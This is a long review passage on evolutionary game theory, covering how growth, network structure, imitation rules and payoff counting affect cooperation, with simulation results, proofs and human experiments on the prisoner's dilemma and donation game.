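Some of the instability occurs even without links. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Instability in Evolutionary Games*, simulated newcomers who copy a random player and rarely mutate, with no payoffs or network. The population still swung between nearly all cooperators and nearly all defectors. With a mutation rate of u = 0.0001 and N = 100 players, a mutant appears about every 10,000 steps and has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over by luck. The population would then reverse about once every million steps, or about a hundred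 times in a run of 100 million.

When Yang and colleagues made successful players more likely to be copied, the population cooperated most of the time but still had short collapses. The number of links had almost no effect as long as newcomers linked to random players. They mainly used the snowdrift game but report similar swings in the prisoner's dilemma. They conclude that collapses can occur even if the network does not evolve.

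Chance matters less in Miller and Knowles's model. Half the newcomers cooperate, so neither strategy can die out for long, and its thousand players are harder to convert by chance than a hundred would be. Cooperating hubs also earn the most, so poorer players are always removed before them. In the model of Cavaliere and colleagues, a hub is as likely to leave as any other player.

When neighbours copy a defecting hub, its income drops within a few rounds, which lets clusters of cooperators recover. If existing players never change strategy, a defector keeps its cooperating neighbours until they happen to leave, so its advantage lasts longer.

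How easily defectors take over probably depends most on how many links players have. In the model of Miller and Knowles, each newcomer brings two links, so the average player always has about four, however successful cooperation becomes. In the model of Cavaliere and colleagues, successful cooperation makes the network denser until a cooperator's neighbours include much of the population, so cooperation loses the protection of small, separate neighbourhoods.

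The lack of any relapse is still weaker evidence than it seems. At ten newcomers per round, a population of 1,000 is replaced about 20 times in 2,000 rounds and about 200 times in 20,000. A collapse that happened once in a hundred thousand replacements of the whole population could easily have gone unseen.

### Newcomers who choose their links more carefully

In *Information Cascades and the Collapse of Cooperation*, Yang, Csikász-Nagy and colleagues (2020) gave newcomers in this kind of model an imperfect ability to tell cooperators from defectors. Each possible partner sends a noisy signal, and the newcomer links to those whose signal falls below a threshold. With the threshold midway between the two strategies, the newcomer accepts about 76 per cent of the cooperators it considers and 24 per cent of the defectors.

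When payoffs mattered little, cooperation did best with a threshold that let newcomers accept partners readily. A more cautious threshold worked better when payoffs mattered a lot, because defection then spread quickly from a single defector in a dense network. Letting newcomers take popularity as a sign of trustworthiness generally reduced cooperation, because if some linked to a defector by mistake, its popularity misled others into doing the same. *Aiding the resilience of cooperation through the use of network rankings* reports a similar trade-off in a related model, where rankings of players raised payoffs but other methods resisted defectors better.

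Akçay (2018), in *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, also let the tendency to form links evolve. Each newborn links to its parent, to each of the parent's neighbours with one probability, and to each of the remaining players with another. It inherits both probabilities from its parent, with small random changes. A cooperator pays a fixed cost and divides a fixed benefit among its neighbours, so having more neighbours does not increase the total benefit it provides.

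When Akçay kept the probability of linking to strangers fixed at a low value, cooperation lasted. When that probability could evolve, cooperation spread quickly at first, but then players who linked to more strangers did better, because almost everyone they met was a cooperator. Links to strangers multiplied until the network no longer kept cooperators together, and cooperation collapsed.

Charging players for each link slowed this process and could preserve cooperation, but the charges sometimes exceeded the population's gains from cooperating. They did not help when a cooperator gave a full benefit to every neighbour, as in the donation game. In such games, if cooperation is worthwhile despite the charge, another link to a cooperator is worthwhile too, so players keep adding links until cooperation fails.

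## What has been proved about growing populations?

Most results so far come from simulations, because exact answers are hard to calculate. A population of 100 players, each of whom cooperates or defects, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. On a general network, the chance that cooperators take over depends on how the population moves among these states. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2017) reports that when payoffs can affect copying with any strength, this problem belongs to a class of problems that probably have no efficient solution. Growth makes the calculation harder because the network also changes.

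Theorists avoid this difficulty by assuming weak selection, as Ohtsuki and colleagues did for static networks. A player's fitness, which determines how likely others are to copy it, is 1 + δu, where u is the player's payoff and δ is close to 0. If δ is 0, payoffs have no effect, a case called neutral drift. For a tiny δ, the fixation probability is its neutral value plus δ times a correction that depends only on how strategies spread under neutral drift.

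Researchers calculate the correction by tracing strategies back in time. Each player copied its strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from another neighbour, and so on. The trails of any two players eventually meet, and the sooner they meet, the more likely the two players are to share a strategy. The calculation needs the average meeting time for each pair of players, or 4,950 averages for 100 players. The 2017 study used this method to solve the weak-selection problem for any static network.

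### A population that grows in stages

Sheng, Li and Wang (2023), in *Evolutionary dynamics on sequential temporal networks*, extended the theory to growing populations, which they treat as a series of ever larger networks, each contained in the next.

1. The first network contains one cooperator in a random position. Everyone else defects.
2. In each generation, all players play the donation game with their neighbours. A player's payoff is its average per link, not its accumulated payoff.
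3. One random player then copies one of its neighbours by the rule behind b/c > k, in which a neighbour's chance is proportional to its fitness and the player's own payoff plays no part.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until everyone uses the same strategy. If everyone defects, cooperation has failed for good.
5. If everyone cooperates, the next newcomers join. They all defect, and their links do not depend on anyone's payoff or strategy. Copying resumes, and the cycle continues until the population reaches its final size N.

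Sheng and colleagues compare the probability that cooperators occupy the whole final network with the probability that a single cooperator would take over a network that started at full size. Under neutral drift, the second probability is 1/N, where N is the number of players in the full-size network.

### The condition when payoffs have no effect

Each link has two ends, one at each player it connects. Under neutral drift, a group of cooperators takes over with a probability equal to the share of all link ends that its members hold.

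This follows because the cooperators' expected gains and losses are equal on each link between a cooperator and a defector. If the defector has k links, it copies the cooperator across this link with probability 1/(Nk) per generation, and the cooperators then gain k link ends. Their expected gain is therefore 1/N. The expected loss from the cooperator copying the defector is also 1/N, so the cooperators' expected share of link ends never changes. Since that share must end at 0 or 1, the chance that it ends at 1 equals its starting value.

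Suppose N₀ players have an average degree of k, and n newcomers then join with m links each, all to existing players. A single cooperator takes over the first network with probability 1/N₀. The existing players, now all cooperators, hold N₀k + mn of the N₀k + 2mn link ends in the larger network. Growth gives cooperation a better chance than the static network if

(1/N₀) · (N₀k + mn)/(N₀k + 2mn) > 1/(N₀ + n).

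This is true whenever n is at least N₀, so that the population at least doubles. If n is smaller than N₀, it is true when

m < N₀k/(N₀ − n).

When a few newcomers join a large population, the condition is close to m < k, so each newcomer must bring fewer links than the average player already has.

The smallest case starts with two linked players, one of whom cooperates. Each is equally likely to copy the other first, so cooperation takes over with probability 1/2. If it does, and a defector then links to one of the two cooperators, the cooperators hold three of the four link ends and take over with probability 3/4. The overall chance is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, compared with 1/3 on a static chain of three. If the newcomer links to both cooperators instead, they hold four of the six link ends, and the overall chance is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as on a static triangle.

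### Which kinds of growth help

Sheng and colleagues give three examples with more than one round of newcomers. The two that start with six players also start with six links, so each player has two neighbours on average.

| Growth | Chance with growth | Chance on the final network |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, then three newcomers, then six | 19.1% | 9.1% |
| Six players, then one newcomer with 2 links, then two with 3 links each | 11.5% | 11.1% |
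| Six players, then one newcomer with 3 links, then two with 4 links each | 10.6% | 11.1% |

Growth helps by splitting a takeover into easier steps. A single cooperator converts a small group more easily than a large one, and the group then faces the next defectors together. The last example fails because the newcomers bring too many links. The limit for the first newcomer is 2.4 links, and a defector with more has too much influence on the players around it.

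The condition holds at every step if m + 1 players start out all linked to one another and newcomers arrive one at a time with m links each. When growth happens in several stages, the formula multiplies together the cooperators' share of link ends at each stage. With m = 3 and growth from 4 to 100 players, this gives a 3.8 per cent chance, compared with 1 per cent on the static network.

Newcomers who link to one another can reverse the result. Suppose the population starts as a linked pair, and three newcomers join at once as a triangle with one link to the pair. The pair then has three of the ten link ends, so cooperators' overall chance of taking over is 1/2 × 3/10 = 15 per cent, below the 20 per cent on the static network of five. If the newcomers instead join one at a time, the chance that cooperators take over the pair and then convert each newcomer before the next joins is 25 per cent.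 Sheng and colleagues likewise show that one of two growth processes with the same first and last networks can give a higher chance than the static network while the other gives a lower one.

The neutral condition depends on how many links the newcomers have, but not on which existing players receive them. Random and preferential attachment therefore give the same chance, and the hubs that mattered so much in the simulations have no special role.

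The benefits b and costs c do not appear in the condition either. Under neutral drift (δ = 0), "cooperator" is only a label, and a single defector among the founders would gain just as much if every other founder and every newcomer cooperated. The condition measures the advantage of starting among the founders. With two stages, this advantage is the same as if the founder had started in the finished network. In the chain of three, one founder has two of the four link ends and the other has one, so a cooperator placed at random in one of the founders' positions in the finished chain wins with probability 3/8, the same as with growth.

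### What weak selection adds

If growth gives a higher chance under neutral drift, it also gives a higher chance when δ is small enough, whatever b and c are. For such small δ, payoffs affect which chance is higher only when the neutral chances are equal, as they are for the triangle.

For small δ, a hand calculation for the triangle gives a chance of (1 − ε)/3 with growth and (1 − 2ε)/3 without it, where ε = δ(b + 2c)/8. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.025, the chances are about 32.8 and 32.3 per cent. Selection works against cooperation in both cases, because each player in a triangle is linked to everyone else, but growth halves the shortfall from 1/3. Selection does not affect the pair's first step, because a player with only one neighbour copies that neighbour whatever it earns.

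Sheng and colleagues also compare critical ratios. Here the critical ratio is the value of b/c above which selection raises the fixation probability above its neutral value, which is a weaker requirement than Gomez Portillo's, under which most players keep cooperating. An exact calculation for a growing network involves a very large system of equations, so they developed an approximation. For a static network whose links are all equally strong, it simplifies to

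(b/c)* ≈ (Nμ₁² − 2μ₂)/(Nμ₁ − 2μ₂),

where μ₁ is the average degree and μ₂ is the average of the squared degrees. If all 100 players have six neighbours, the critical ratio is about 6.7, and it approaches 6 as the population grows, in line with b/c > k.

The critical ratio is negative when 2μ₂ exceeds Nμ₁, as in very dense networks, and is −2 for the triangle. When the ratio is negative, selection does not favour cooperation however large the benefit. It instead favours spite, in which a player gives up some of its own payoff to harm its neighbours. In an earlier version of the paper, Sheng, Li and Wang (2021) cite a finding that selection fails to favour cooperation on roughly a third of static networks. They also give three examples of six-player networks on which growth improves the critical ratio.

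| Critical ratio on the static network | Critical ratio with growth |
|---|---|
| 71.2 | 5.7 |
| No ratio is enough | 2,575 |
| −217 | 5.6 |

In the second example, growth makes cooperation possible, but only at a ratio that hardly any real interaction would reach. Starting with more cooperators does not by itself lower that ratio much. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) shows that on large networks where everyone has k neighbours, the critical ratio is close to k, however many cooperators there are at the start and wherever they are placed.

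### How far the simulations and data agree

Sheng and colleagues simulated networks that grew to 100 players in at least 95 stages, with a million runs per setting. Growth raised the fixation probability on square lattices, random networks where everyone had six neighbours, and two kinds of scale-free network. The advantage remained under weak selection for a wide range of benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c).

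They also dropped the assumption that newcomers arrive only after copying has finished, and let just g generations pass between arrivals. Even at g = 1, the neutral chance was above the static value of 1 per cent on all four networks. It was 1.03 per cent on the random networks, 1.49 per cent on the lattices and about 3 per cent on both scale-free networks. The chance rose with g, because cooperators had longer to take over while the population was small. At g = 10, cooperators also took over the whole population faster than on the static networks.

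In a larger test of 30,000 random networks with 20 to 50 players, growth beat the static network in 83 per cent of cases with only two stages, 96 per cent with ten stages, and nearly 100 per cent with every stage. Growth improved the critical ratio less consistently. Among the four networks of 100 players, the earlier version singles out the random networks as a case where growth improved both measures.

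Finally, Sheng and colleagues built growing networks from contact records from a scientific conference, a gallery, and an office building in two different years. Growth raised the fixation probability in all four networks. At the conference it also lowered the approximate critical ratio from 70 to 54, which is still very high. The ratios for the office networks were negative, and Sheng and colleagues conclude that growth there favoured spite. The people in these records did not play the game, so the data can be used to test whether real networks grow in a way that meets the condition, but not whether people behave as the model assumes.

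### Growth without a network

Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2010), in *Evolutionary game theory in growing populations*, found a different benefit of growth in a population where everyone meets everyone. Players reproduce and die at random, and pass their strategy to their offspring rather than copying one another. The model represents microbes such as *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, in which cooperating cells release a substance that helps the whole colony take up iron.

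If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator's relative fitness is 1 + s(bx − c) and a defector's is 1 + sbx, where s is the strength of selection. Defectors therefore always reproduce faster than cooperators in the same population. But everyone's birth rate is multiplied by 1 + px, so a population with more cooperators grows faster. With N individuals, the death rate is N/K, which limits the population to about K(1 + px).

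Chance matters most while a population is small. Suppose several populations start with four members, half of them cooperators. After a few births, some will have 75 per cent cooperators and others 25 per cent. If selection later reduces these shares to 70 and 20 per cent, two such populations can grow to 800 and 300 members when K = 100 and p = 10. Together they contain 620 cooperators among 1,100 members, or 56 per cent, even though the share of cooperators fell in each population. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

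Melbinger and colleagues averaged 10,000 simulated populations in this way and found that the share of cooperators rose for a time. They derived an approximate condition for the rise, where N₀ is the starting size and x₀ the starting share of cooperators:

s·N₀ < p/(1 + px₀).

With s = 0.05, p = 10 and x₀ = 0.5, the starting population must have fewer than about 33 members. *Evolutionary and Population Dynamics* (Cremer, Melbinger and Frey, 2011) gives a stricter condition with 2N₀ in place of N₀, which lowers the limit to about 17. In larger populations, chance differences are too small to outweigh selection. The formulas come from an expansion that approximates random fluctuations, and they matched the simulations well.

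The gain fades because births and deaths continue after a population reaches its maximum size. Defectors still reproduce faster, so cooperators eventually die out in each population, which shrinks to about K. Cremer and colleagues found that the gain can become permanent if cells neither reproduce nor die once the population is full, because selection then stops. They could not derive an exact condition for this. Repeatedly starting new populations from a few members could also preserve the gain.

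This mechanism works only if cooperators make their population grow faster, and they do not in the network models that add a fixed number of newcomers per round. It also describes an average over many populations, so it does not permanently protect any single population from defectors.

### Results for populations of fixed size

Theory has gone further for populations that do not grow. In *Promoters of cooperation in evolutionary games*, Svoboda and Chatterjee (2025) proved that for every selection strength and every b/c above 1, some network promotes cooperation. Earlier results of this kind covered only weak selection and ratios above 1.5. Each of their networks also works for a range of ratios and selection strengths around the chosen values. But they construct the network to suit the game, and all its players are present from the start.

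Networks can also change while the number of players stays the same. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (2023) reports that when a population moves between network structures, a single cooperator is more likely to take over than on a static network, and does so faster. This result also comes from the theory of weak selection.

Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, studied links that respond quickly to behaviour. Each player has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and the strength of the link between two players is the average of their levels. Players move towards the levels of their neighbours, and the Fermi rule gives more weight to neighbours who earn more. No players join or leave during the process, and Russell and colleagues derive equations for the limit as the fixed number of players goes to infinity.

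They prove that, without random changes in behaviour, everyone ends up at the same level of cooperation. If the population starts with full cooperators and full defectors, the average level never falls when b is at least 3c and the starting share of cooperators is between

c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c).

With b = 5 and c = 1, this range is 25 to 75 per cent. At b = 3c it shrinks to a single value, 50 per cent. Cooperators must be common enough that the benefits from their stronger links exceed the cost of their extra giving. If their starting share is strictly inside the range, the final level approaches full cooperation as the selection intensity β increases, so the result is not limited to weak selection.

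Russell and colleagues also added random changes in behaviour and proved that the population then has at least one stable long-run distribution of cooperation levels if the variance of these changes is above 4. The proof does not cover the simulation in which they show such a population becoming more cooperative, because that simulation uses a variance of 0.01.

### Where the proofs stop

Of these results, the stage model of Sheng and colleagues is the closest to the growing networks in the simulations. They describe evolutionary preferential attachment as a typical case of their rule and say that the rule can explain the earlier simulations, but their proof does not establish this. It assumes a single founding cooperator, and newcomers who all defect and form links without regard to payoffs. None of these assumptions holds in those simulations.

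It also covers only neutral drift and weak selection, while most of the simulations use rules in which copying depends strongly on payoffs. Svoboda and Chatterjee prove results for strong selection, but only for networks they design themselves. In a growing population, the growth rule determines the network, which may not have a suitable shape.

The proof only partly covers newcomers who mostly defect. It applies when all newcomers defect, as in Gomez Portillo's models, but only if they arrive once everyone else cooperates. Gomez Portillo let defectors arrive while players were still converting earlier ones to cooperation, and Sheng and colleagues rely mainly on simulations for that case. If a few newcomers cooperate, the formula no longer applies, because cooperation can return after it has died out.

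The proof also compares chances only at a fixed final size. Under neutral drift, even an established cooperative population does not last if growth never ends. If newcomers arrive one at a time with the same number of links, the formula gives a network of 5,000 cooperators about a 71 per cent chance of still being all cooperators when it reaches 10,000 players, and a 35 per cent chance at 40,000. The chance keeps falling towards zero, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the population size. Gomez Portillo's simulations suggest that strong enough payoffs stop the decline when b/c is above a critical value, but nobody has proved this.

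## Do the results hold for other ways of imitating and counting payoffs, and do people imitate like this?

In most models of growing networks, players copy by proportional imitation or the Fermi rule and add up their payoffs over all their links. On static networks, changing the imitation rule or the way payoffs are counted can determine whether cooperators survive. Experiments suggest that people do not copy high earners as these rules assume.

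### Copying the best neighbour or a random one

Roca and colleagues placed 10,000 players on static networks and compared five copying rules over a wide range of payoffs, with 100 runs for each game. The networks were lattices with four, six or eight neighbours per player, and random networks in which every player had the same number of links. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose clearly only when players copied their best-earning neighbour. Under proportional imitation, the Fermi rule and two other rules that involve chance, nearly everyone still defected over most of the payoff range. The Fermi rule at β = 10 gave much the same results as proportional imitation, and the lattice made less difference as β fell to 1 and 0.1.

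In *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review by the same three researchers, a lattice with eight neighbours per player helps cooperators up to a temptation T of about 1.7 when players copy their best neighbour, but only up to about 1.15 under proportional imitation.

The difference shows at the straight border described earlier, where cooperators earn 5 and defectors 4.5 in the weak game at T = 1.5. If players copy their best neighbour, all the defectors along the border become cooperators at once, so the border moves forward and stays straight.

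Under proportional imitation, a border defector picks a cooperator three times in eight and copies it with probability 0.5/(8 × 1.5), so it switches about once in 64 rounds, usually alone. It then earns only 3, while the defectors on either side of it have four cooperating neighbours each and earn 6, so it copies one of them with probability 1/16 per round. Border cooperators further along, who earn 5, can also copy those two defectors. The border becomes uneven, and the defectors at the uneven points earn the most.

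Triangles in a lattice help cooperators under all the copying rules. Cooperators did better on lattices than on random networks of the same degree only when the lattices contained triangles, and a lattice where each player has four neighbours has none. Roca and colleagues explain that a defector who copies a cooperator in a triangle is already linked to another of that cooperator's neighbours, who probably cooperates too. But the effect was large mainly in the stag hunt, and in the prisoner's dilemma it was substantial only when players copied their best neighbour.

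The results still depend on the copying rule when players have unequal degrees. *Evolutionary game theory* compares networks with an average degree of 8 whose degrees are equal, moderately unequal or scale-free. Under proportional imitation, greater inequality clearly helped cooperators in the snowdrift game but helped them less in the prisoner's dilemma. When players copied their best neighbour, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was highest on the moderately unequal networks. The best-known results for scale-free networks come from the weak prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation survives more easily.

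### Mixing two copying rules

Real imitators may not always find the best earner among their neighbours. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, let each player use proportional imitation with probability ρ at every update and copy its best neighbour otherwise. In a game with T = 1.1 where an exploited cooperator loses 0.7, everyone ended up defecting when players used either rule alone, but nearly everyone cooperated over a wide range of ρ.

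If players only copy their highest-earning neighbour, a straight border between cooperators and defectors does not move in this game. Border defectors earn 3.3 and border cooperators 2.9, so no defector switches. The cooperators do not switch either, because each has a cooperating neighbour behind the border who earns 8.

Proportional imitation can break the deadlock in the following way.

1. A border cooperator copies a defector. The nearest defectors lose a cooperating neighbour, and the one directly opposite now earns 2.2, as do the two beside it.
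2. One of these defectors copies a border cooperator who still earns 2.9.
3. A defector next to the new cooperator now has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4.4. It also touches a cooperator with six cooperating neighbours, who earns 4.6.
4. Defectors who copy their best neighbour switch one after another, and the border advances a row.

When ρ is small, the border advances if 2T − S is below 3, where S is the payoff of an exploited cooperator. If players only copy their best neighbour, T − S must be below 5/3. In the weak game, mixing therefore lowers the T below which the border advances from 1.67 to 1.5. In the donation game, both conditions reduce to r > 4, so mixing doesn't change when the border advances. Mixing helps the border advance when the temptation is low and exploited cooperators lose a lot.

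Mixing the rules also raised cooperation on scale-free networks. But when ρ was small, the results there depended strongly on whether players updated all at once or one at a time.

### Letting players copy the rule as well

Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2010), in *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, study a model in which a player who copies a neighbour's strategy also adopts that neighbour's way of choosing whom to copy. Moyano and Sánchez had already tried this on square lattices.

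They ran the weak game on static networks, ranging from random to scale-free, with 5,000 players and an average degree of 6. Half the players cooperated at the start. Each run began with players using two of three rules: proportional imitation, copying the best neighbour, and a "Moran" rule. A Moran player always copies a neighbour, chosen with probability proportional to payoff, so it may copy one who earns less than it does.

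| Rules present at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Proportional imitation and Moran | Proportional imitation replaced Moran on every network |
| Best neighbour and Moran | Where both survived, cooperators mostly copied the best neighbour and defectors used Moran |
| Proportional imitation and best neighbour | Proportional imitation usually prevailed, but best-neighbour copying survived at some temptations |

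Part of the explanation is that players whose rule makes them switch often also tend to lose that rule. A Moran player with equally successful neighbours, half of whom use proportional imitation, has an even chance of losing its rule in a single round, while a proportional imitator may keep its rule for dozens of rounds. Cardillo and colleagues note that an earlier test, in which some players updated only every tenth round, showed that updating speed alone could not account for all the results.

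Cooperation was often higher than when everyone used the same fixed rule. On scale-free networks, for example, a few players who copied their best neighbour raised cooperation among a majority of proportional imitators. At intermediate temptations on the less unequal networks, cooperation came mainly from the players who copied their best neighbour, while the proportional imitators defected.

The results give some support to the use of proportional imitation in the models with growing networks. But Cardillo and colleagues compared only two rules at a time and did not include the Fermi rule. Their networks were also fully built before play began.

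### Which rules the growing models have used

Researchers have tried some of these changes in growing models. Gomez Portillo obtained similar results with proportional imitation and the Fermi rule, but the checks he lists in *Building Cooperative Networks* do not include copying the best neighbour. Poncela and colleagues tried that rule in their 2008 model and got similar results, and Toyota used it throughout.

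A hand calculation suggests that copying the best neighbour would make a growing population safer against newcomers who defect. In the earlier example at b = 3 and c = 1, a newcomer defects against two cooperators and earns 6, which is more than one of the cooperators earns. Under proportional imitation, that cooperator may switch to defection. If it instead copies its best neighbour, who earns 18, it keeps cooperating. The newcomer copies its other neighbour, who earns 19, and the invasion ends after one round.

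The same rule would make a defecting hub more dangerous. If a hub with fifty cooperating neighbours starts to defect, it earns 150, and every neighbour not linked to a higher earner copies it at once. Under proportional imitation, only a few would switch in the first round. This matters most when players sometimes change strategy spontaneously.

### When extra links stop paying

If players compare average payoffs per link, hubs lose the advantage that lets them resist defecting newcomers. Gomez Portillo notes that on static networks, unequal degrees also stop helping cooperation when players compare payoffs this way. He also considers it unrealistic for players to collect the full payoff from every link, since each link takes time and other limited resources.

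Link costs have a milder effect. A cost of h per link lowers a player's payoff from every game by h. *Evolutionary game theory* points out that subtracting a constant from all payoffs leaves the outcome unchanged under proportional imitation or best-neighbour copying if all players have the same number of links. If they don't, the subtraction lowers the total payoffs of well-linked players more than those of others.

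The earlier comparison between a cooperator and a defecting newcomer shows how much this matters. The newcomer earns m(b − h) from its m links, and the cooperator earns k(b − c − h) − (c + h) if its k other neighbours cooperate. The cooperator earns more if

k > (m(b − h) + c + h) / (b − c − h).

The table uses b = 3, c = 1 and m = 2.

| Cost per link (h) | Cooperating neighbours needed |
|---|---|
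| 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 12 |
| 2 or more | No number is enough |

At h = 2, cooperators gain nothing from links to each other, so having more cooperating neighbours does not help them. In Akçay's model, charging for links could help cooperation because it discouraged players from adding too many. Here the growth rule fixes the number of links, so the charge only weakens the cooperators who already have them.

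Gomez Portillo tested a compromise between accumulated and average payoffs. A player with up to K links keeps its full payoff P. With k links, where k is greater than K, its effective payoff is

P × K/k,

which is its average payoff per link multiplied by K. Suppose K = 10, b = 2.8 and c = 1. A hub with 100 links, 80 of them to cooperators, earns 124 in total, but its effective payoff is 12.4. A player with ten cooperating neighbours has an effective payoff of 18. The cap thus removes the hub's lead over players of moderate degree, but both still earn more than a newcomer who defects against one cooperator and earns 2.8.

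He ran the simulations at r = 2.8 on Model A networks, where each newcomer arrives with a single link. Cooperation took over abruptly once K passed a critical value. That value hardly changed as m rose to 32 and did not depend on population size. Cooperation in growing populations therefore does not require unlimited incomes, although well-linked players must still earn more than newcomers.

We can see roughly why a moderate cap is enough here by comparing two payoffs. A well-linked cooperator among cooperators has an effective payoff of about K(b − c) and the newcomer earns b, so the cooperator earns more if K > r/(r − 1), which is about 1.6 at r = 2.8. The critical K in a simulation should be higher, because many cooperators have few links or defecting neighbours.

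If newcomers brought all m links at once, they would earn mb, and the cap would have to exceed about m·r/(r − 1). At r = 2.8 this is about 6 for m = 4 and 50 for m = 32. The finding that the critical cap hardly depends on m therefore probably relies on newcomers arriving with one link.

Gomez Portillo infers from these results that players could also age and die without greatly changing the conditions for cooperation. If a player of moderate degree protects its neighbours nearly as well as a large hub, the loss of any one hub matters less.

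The number of games played before anyone copies can also matter. *Evolutionary game theory* describes a population without a network. Pairs of players meet at random, and after a fixed number of meetings one player reproduces, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff. In one example, a player earns more by cooperating whatever the other player does. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0.01 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 0.25 and the defector 0.75.

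If only one pair meets before each reproduction, defectors take over from almost any starting point. When both players use the same strategy, that strategy reproduces whatever their payoffs, so payoffs matter only in mixed pairs, where the defector is three times as likely to reproduce. Cooperation begins to win with two or three meetings. The growing models avoid this effect because every player meets all its neighbours before anyone copies.

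### What people do on a fixed network

All these rules assume that players want to know how much their neighbours earn. Most early experiments, including one by Traulsen and colleagues in 2010, used networks too small for large clusters of cooperators to form. In an experiment published in 2012, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared a much larger lattice with a much larger network of unequal degrees, and found that unequal degrees did not promote cooperation (*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a prisoner's dilemma*).

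*How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) summarises this experiment and an earlier large one by Grujić and colleagues. About half the participants cooperated at first, and the level of cooperation was later roughly 30 to 40 per cent. The network did not affect the overall outcome.

Grujić, Traulsen, Gracia-Lázaro and others then analysed several experiments together. They found that participants did not base their decisions on other people's payoffs, but cooperated more when more of their neighbours had cooperated, a pattern called conditional cooperation. The analysis could not fully exclude one imitation rule, copying the best neighbour, but that rule fitted only if about 30 per cent of actions were mistakes. Choosing by coin toss would produce mistakes half the time, so the rule predicts behaviour only moderately better than chance.

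Cimini and Sánchez asked which copying or learning rules would make the network irrelevant. They simulated seven fixed rules on a lattice, a random network, a scale-free network, two real communication networks and a network that they rewired after every round. Each player started with a random probability of cooperating, between 0 and 1, and revised it every ten rounds in most simulations. The table gives the results for T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, which is equivalent to a donation game at r = 3.

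| Rule | Uses neighbours' payoffs? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Yes | Nearly everyone defects, except for some cooperation around hubs |
| Fermi rule with rare mistakes | Yes | Much the same as proportional imitation |
| Copy oneself or a neighbour in proportion to payoff | Yes | Cooperation survives on static networks, at a level that depends on the network |
| Copy the best neighbour | Yes | Much the same as copying in proportion to payoff |
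| Copy a random neighbour | No | Average cooperation stays near one half on every network |
| Best response | No | Everyone defects on every network |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 30 to 40 per cent cooperation on every network |

Under best response, a player works out which choice would have given it the highest payoff against its neighbours' last choices and moves a small step towards it. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in the donation game, so every player becomes steadily less cooperative on any network. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009), which examines this rule in more detail, likewise concludes that networks promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only when players copy their best neighbour.

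Under reinforcement learning, a player tends to repeat a choice if its payoff per link was at least as high as the player's target. The result in the table assumes that this target lies between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The player looks only at its own choices and payoffs, so it does not matter who is linked to whom.

Cimini and Sánchez conclude that researchers should not use payoff-based copying to model people. Their simulations show that rules without payoff comparison would explain why the network made no difference, but not which rule people use, because several rules in the table are equally insensitive to the network. Reinforcement learning matches the observed level of cooperation best, but the seven rules did not include conditional cooperation in the form the participants showed.

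Experiments on static networks also disagree. Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2022), in *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks*, cite a 2014 experiment by Rand, Nowak and colleagues that found more cooperation on static networks, but they consider the evidence for networks whose links can change much stronger.

### When people can change partners

In 2011 Rand, Arbesman and Christakis reported an experiment in which participants could make and break links during the game. Bara and colleagues describe three conditions that such experiments typically compare. Nobody can change a link in the fixed condition, while 10 per cent of all pairs can change theirs each round in the viscous condition and 30 per cent can in the fluid condition. Cooperation was higher in the fluid condition than in the other two. Participants rarely cut links with cooperators, so cooperators ended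 up with more partners.

To study why this helps, Bara and colleagues simulated 20 players with b = 100 and c = 50, 15 of whom cooperated at first. At each step, one player from a randomly chosen pair decided whether the two would be linked. It linked to the other player if that player cooperated and cut any link if that player defected. If no strategies change, every pair of cooperators ends up linked and no pair of defectors does. A cooperator and a defector are linked about half the time, because the defector restores the link whenever it decides.

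This forms a core of cooperators with defectors around its edge, but it does not make cooperation pay better. On average, a cooperator has 14 cooperating and 2.5 defecting neighbours and earns 575. A defector has 7.5 cooperating neighbours and earns 750. If a large population has a share x of cooperators, the same calculation shows that cooperators earn more only if

r > 1 + 1/x.

The ratio must therefore exceed 2 even when almost everyone cooperates, and 2.33 when three quarters of players do, but in these simulations it is exactly 2. If both players had to agree to a link, defectors would have no cooperating partners and would earn nothing.

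When Bara and colleagues let players copy neighbours who earned more, defection spread unless links changed at least ten times as fast as strategies. They found that this threshold largely reflects the length of the simulation. At a ratio of ten, every pair had reconsidered its link about five times by the end, while only about half the possible strategy updates had taken place. With more time, the remaining cooperators would have switched too. Experiments last only tens of rounds, so partner change could similarly seem to protect cooperators better than it would in the long run.

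Partner change has a more lasting effect on conditional cooperators, because it changes the share of their neighbours who cooperate. In one version of the model, a cooperator switches if more than 20 per cent of its neighbours defect, and a defector switches if more than 80 per cent of its neighbours cooperate. With 5 defectors among 20 players and links formed at random, about 26 per cent of a cooperator's neighbours defect on average, so a typical cooperator switches. Once players have changed partners, only 15 per cent do, and the cooperator continues to cooperate. A defector's few remaining neighbours all cooperate, so it switches to cooperation.

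In the simulations with these thresholds, defection was widespread when players changed strategy quickly, and cooperation was higher when they changed partners quickly. Cooperation survived at every speed if the first cooperators were the best-connected players in a scale-free network. When more than half of a cooperator's neighbours had to defect before it switched, cooperation rose at every speed.

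One starting arrangement resembles a growing population. All 15 cooperators were linked to one another, and the 5 defectors had no links until they joined the group one by one. Among players who copied higher earners, cooperation did well when strategies changed quickly relative to links, because the group converted each defector before others could join. It did worst at intermediate speeds, when several defectors joined before any of them switched. The same competition between arrivals and conversions limits how fast Gomez Portillo's populations can grow.

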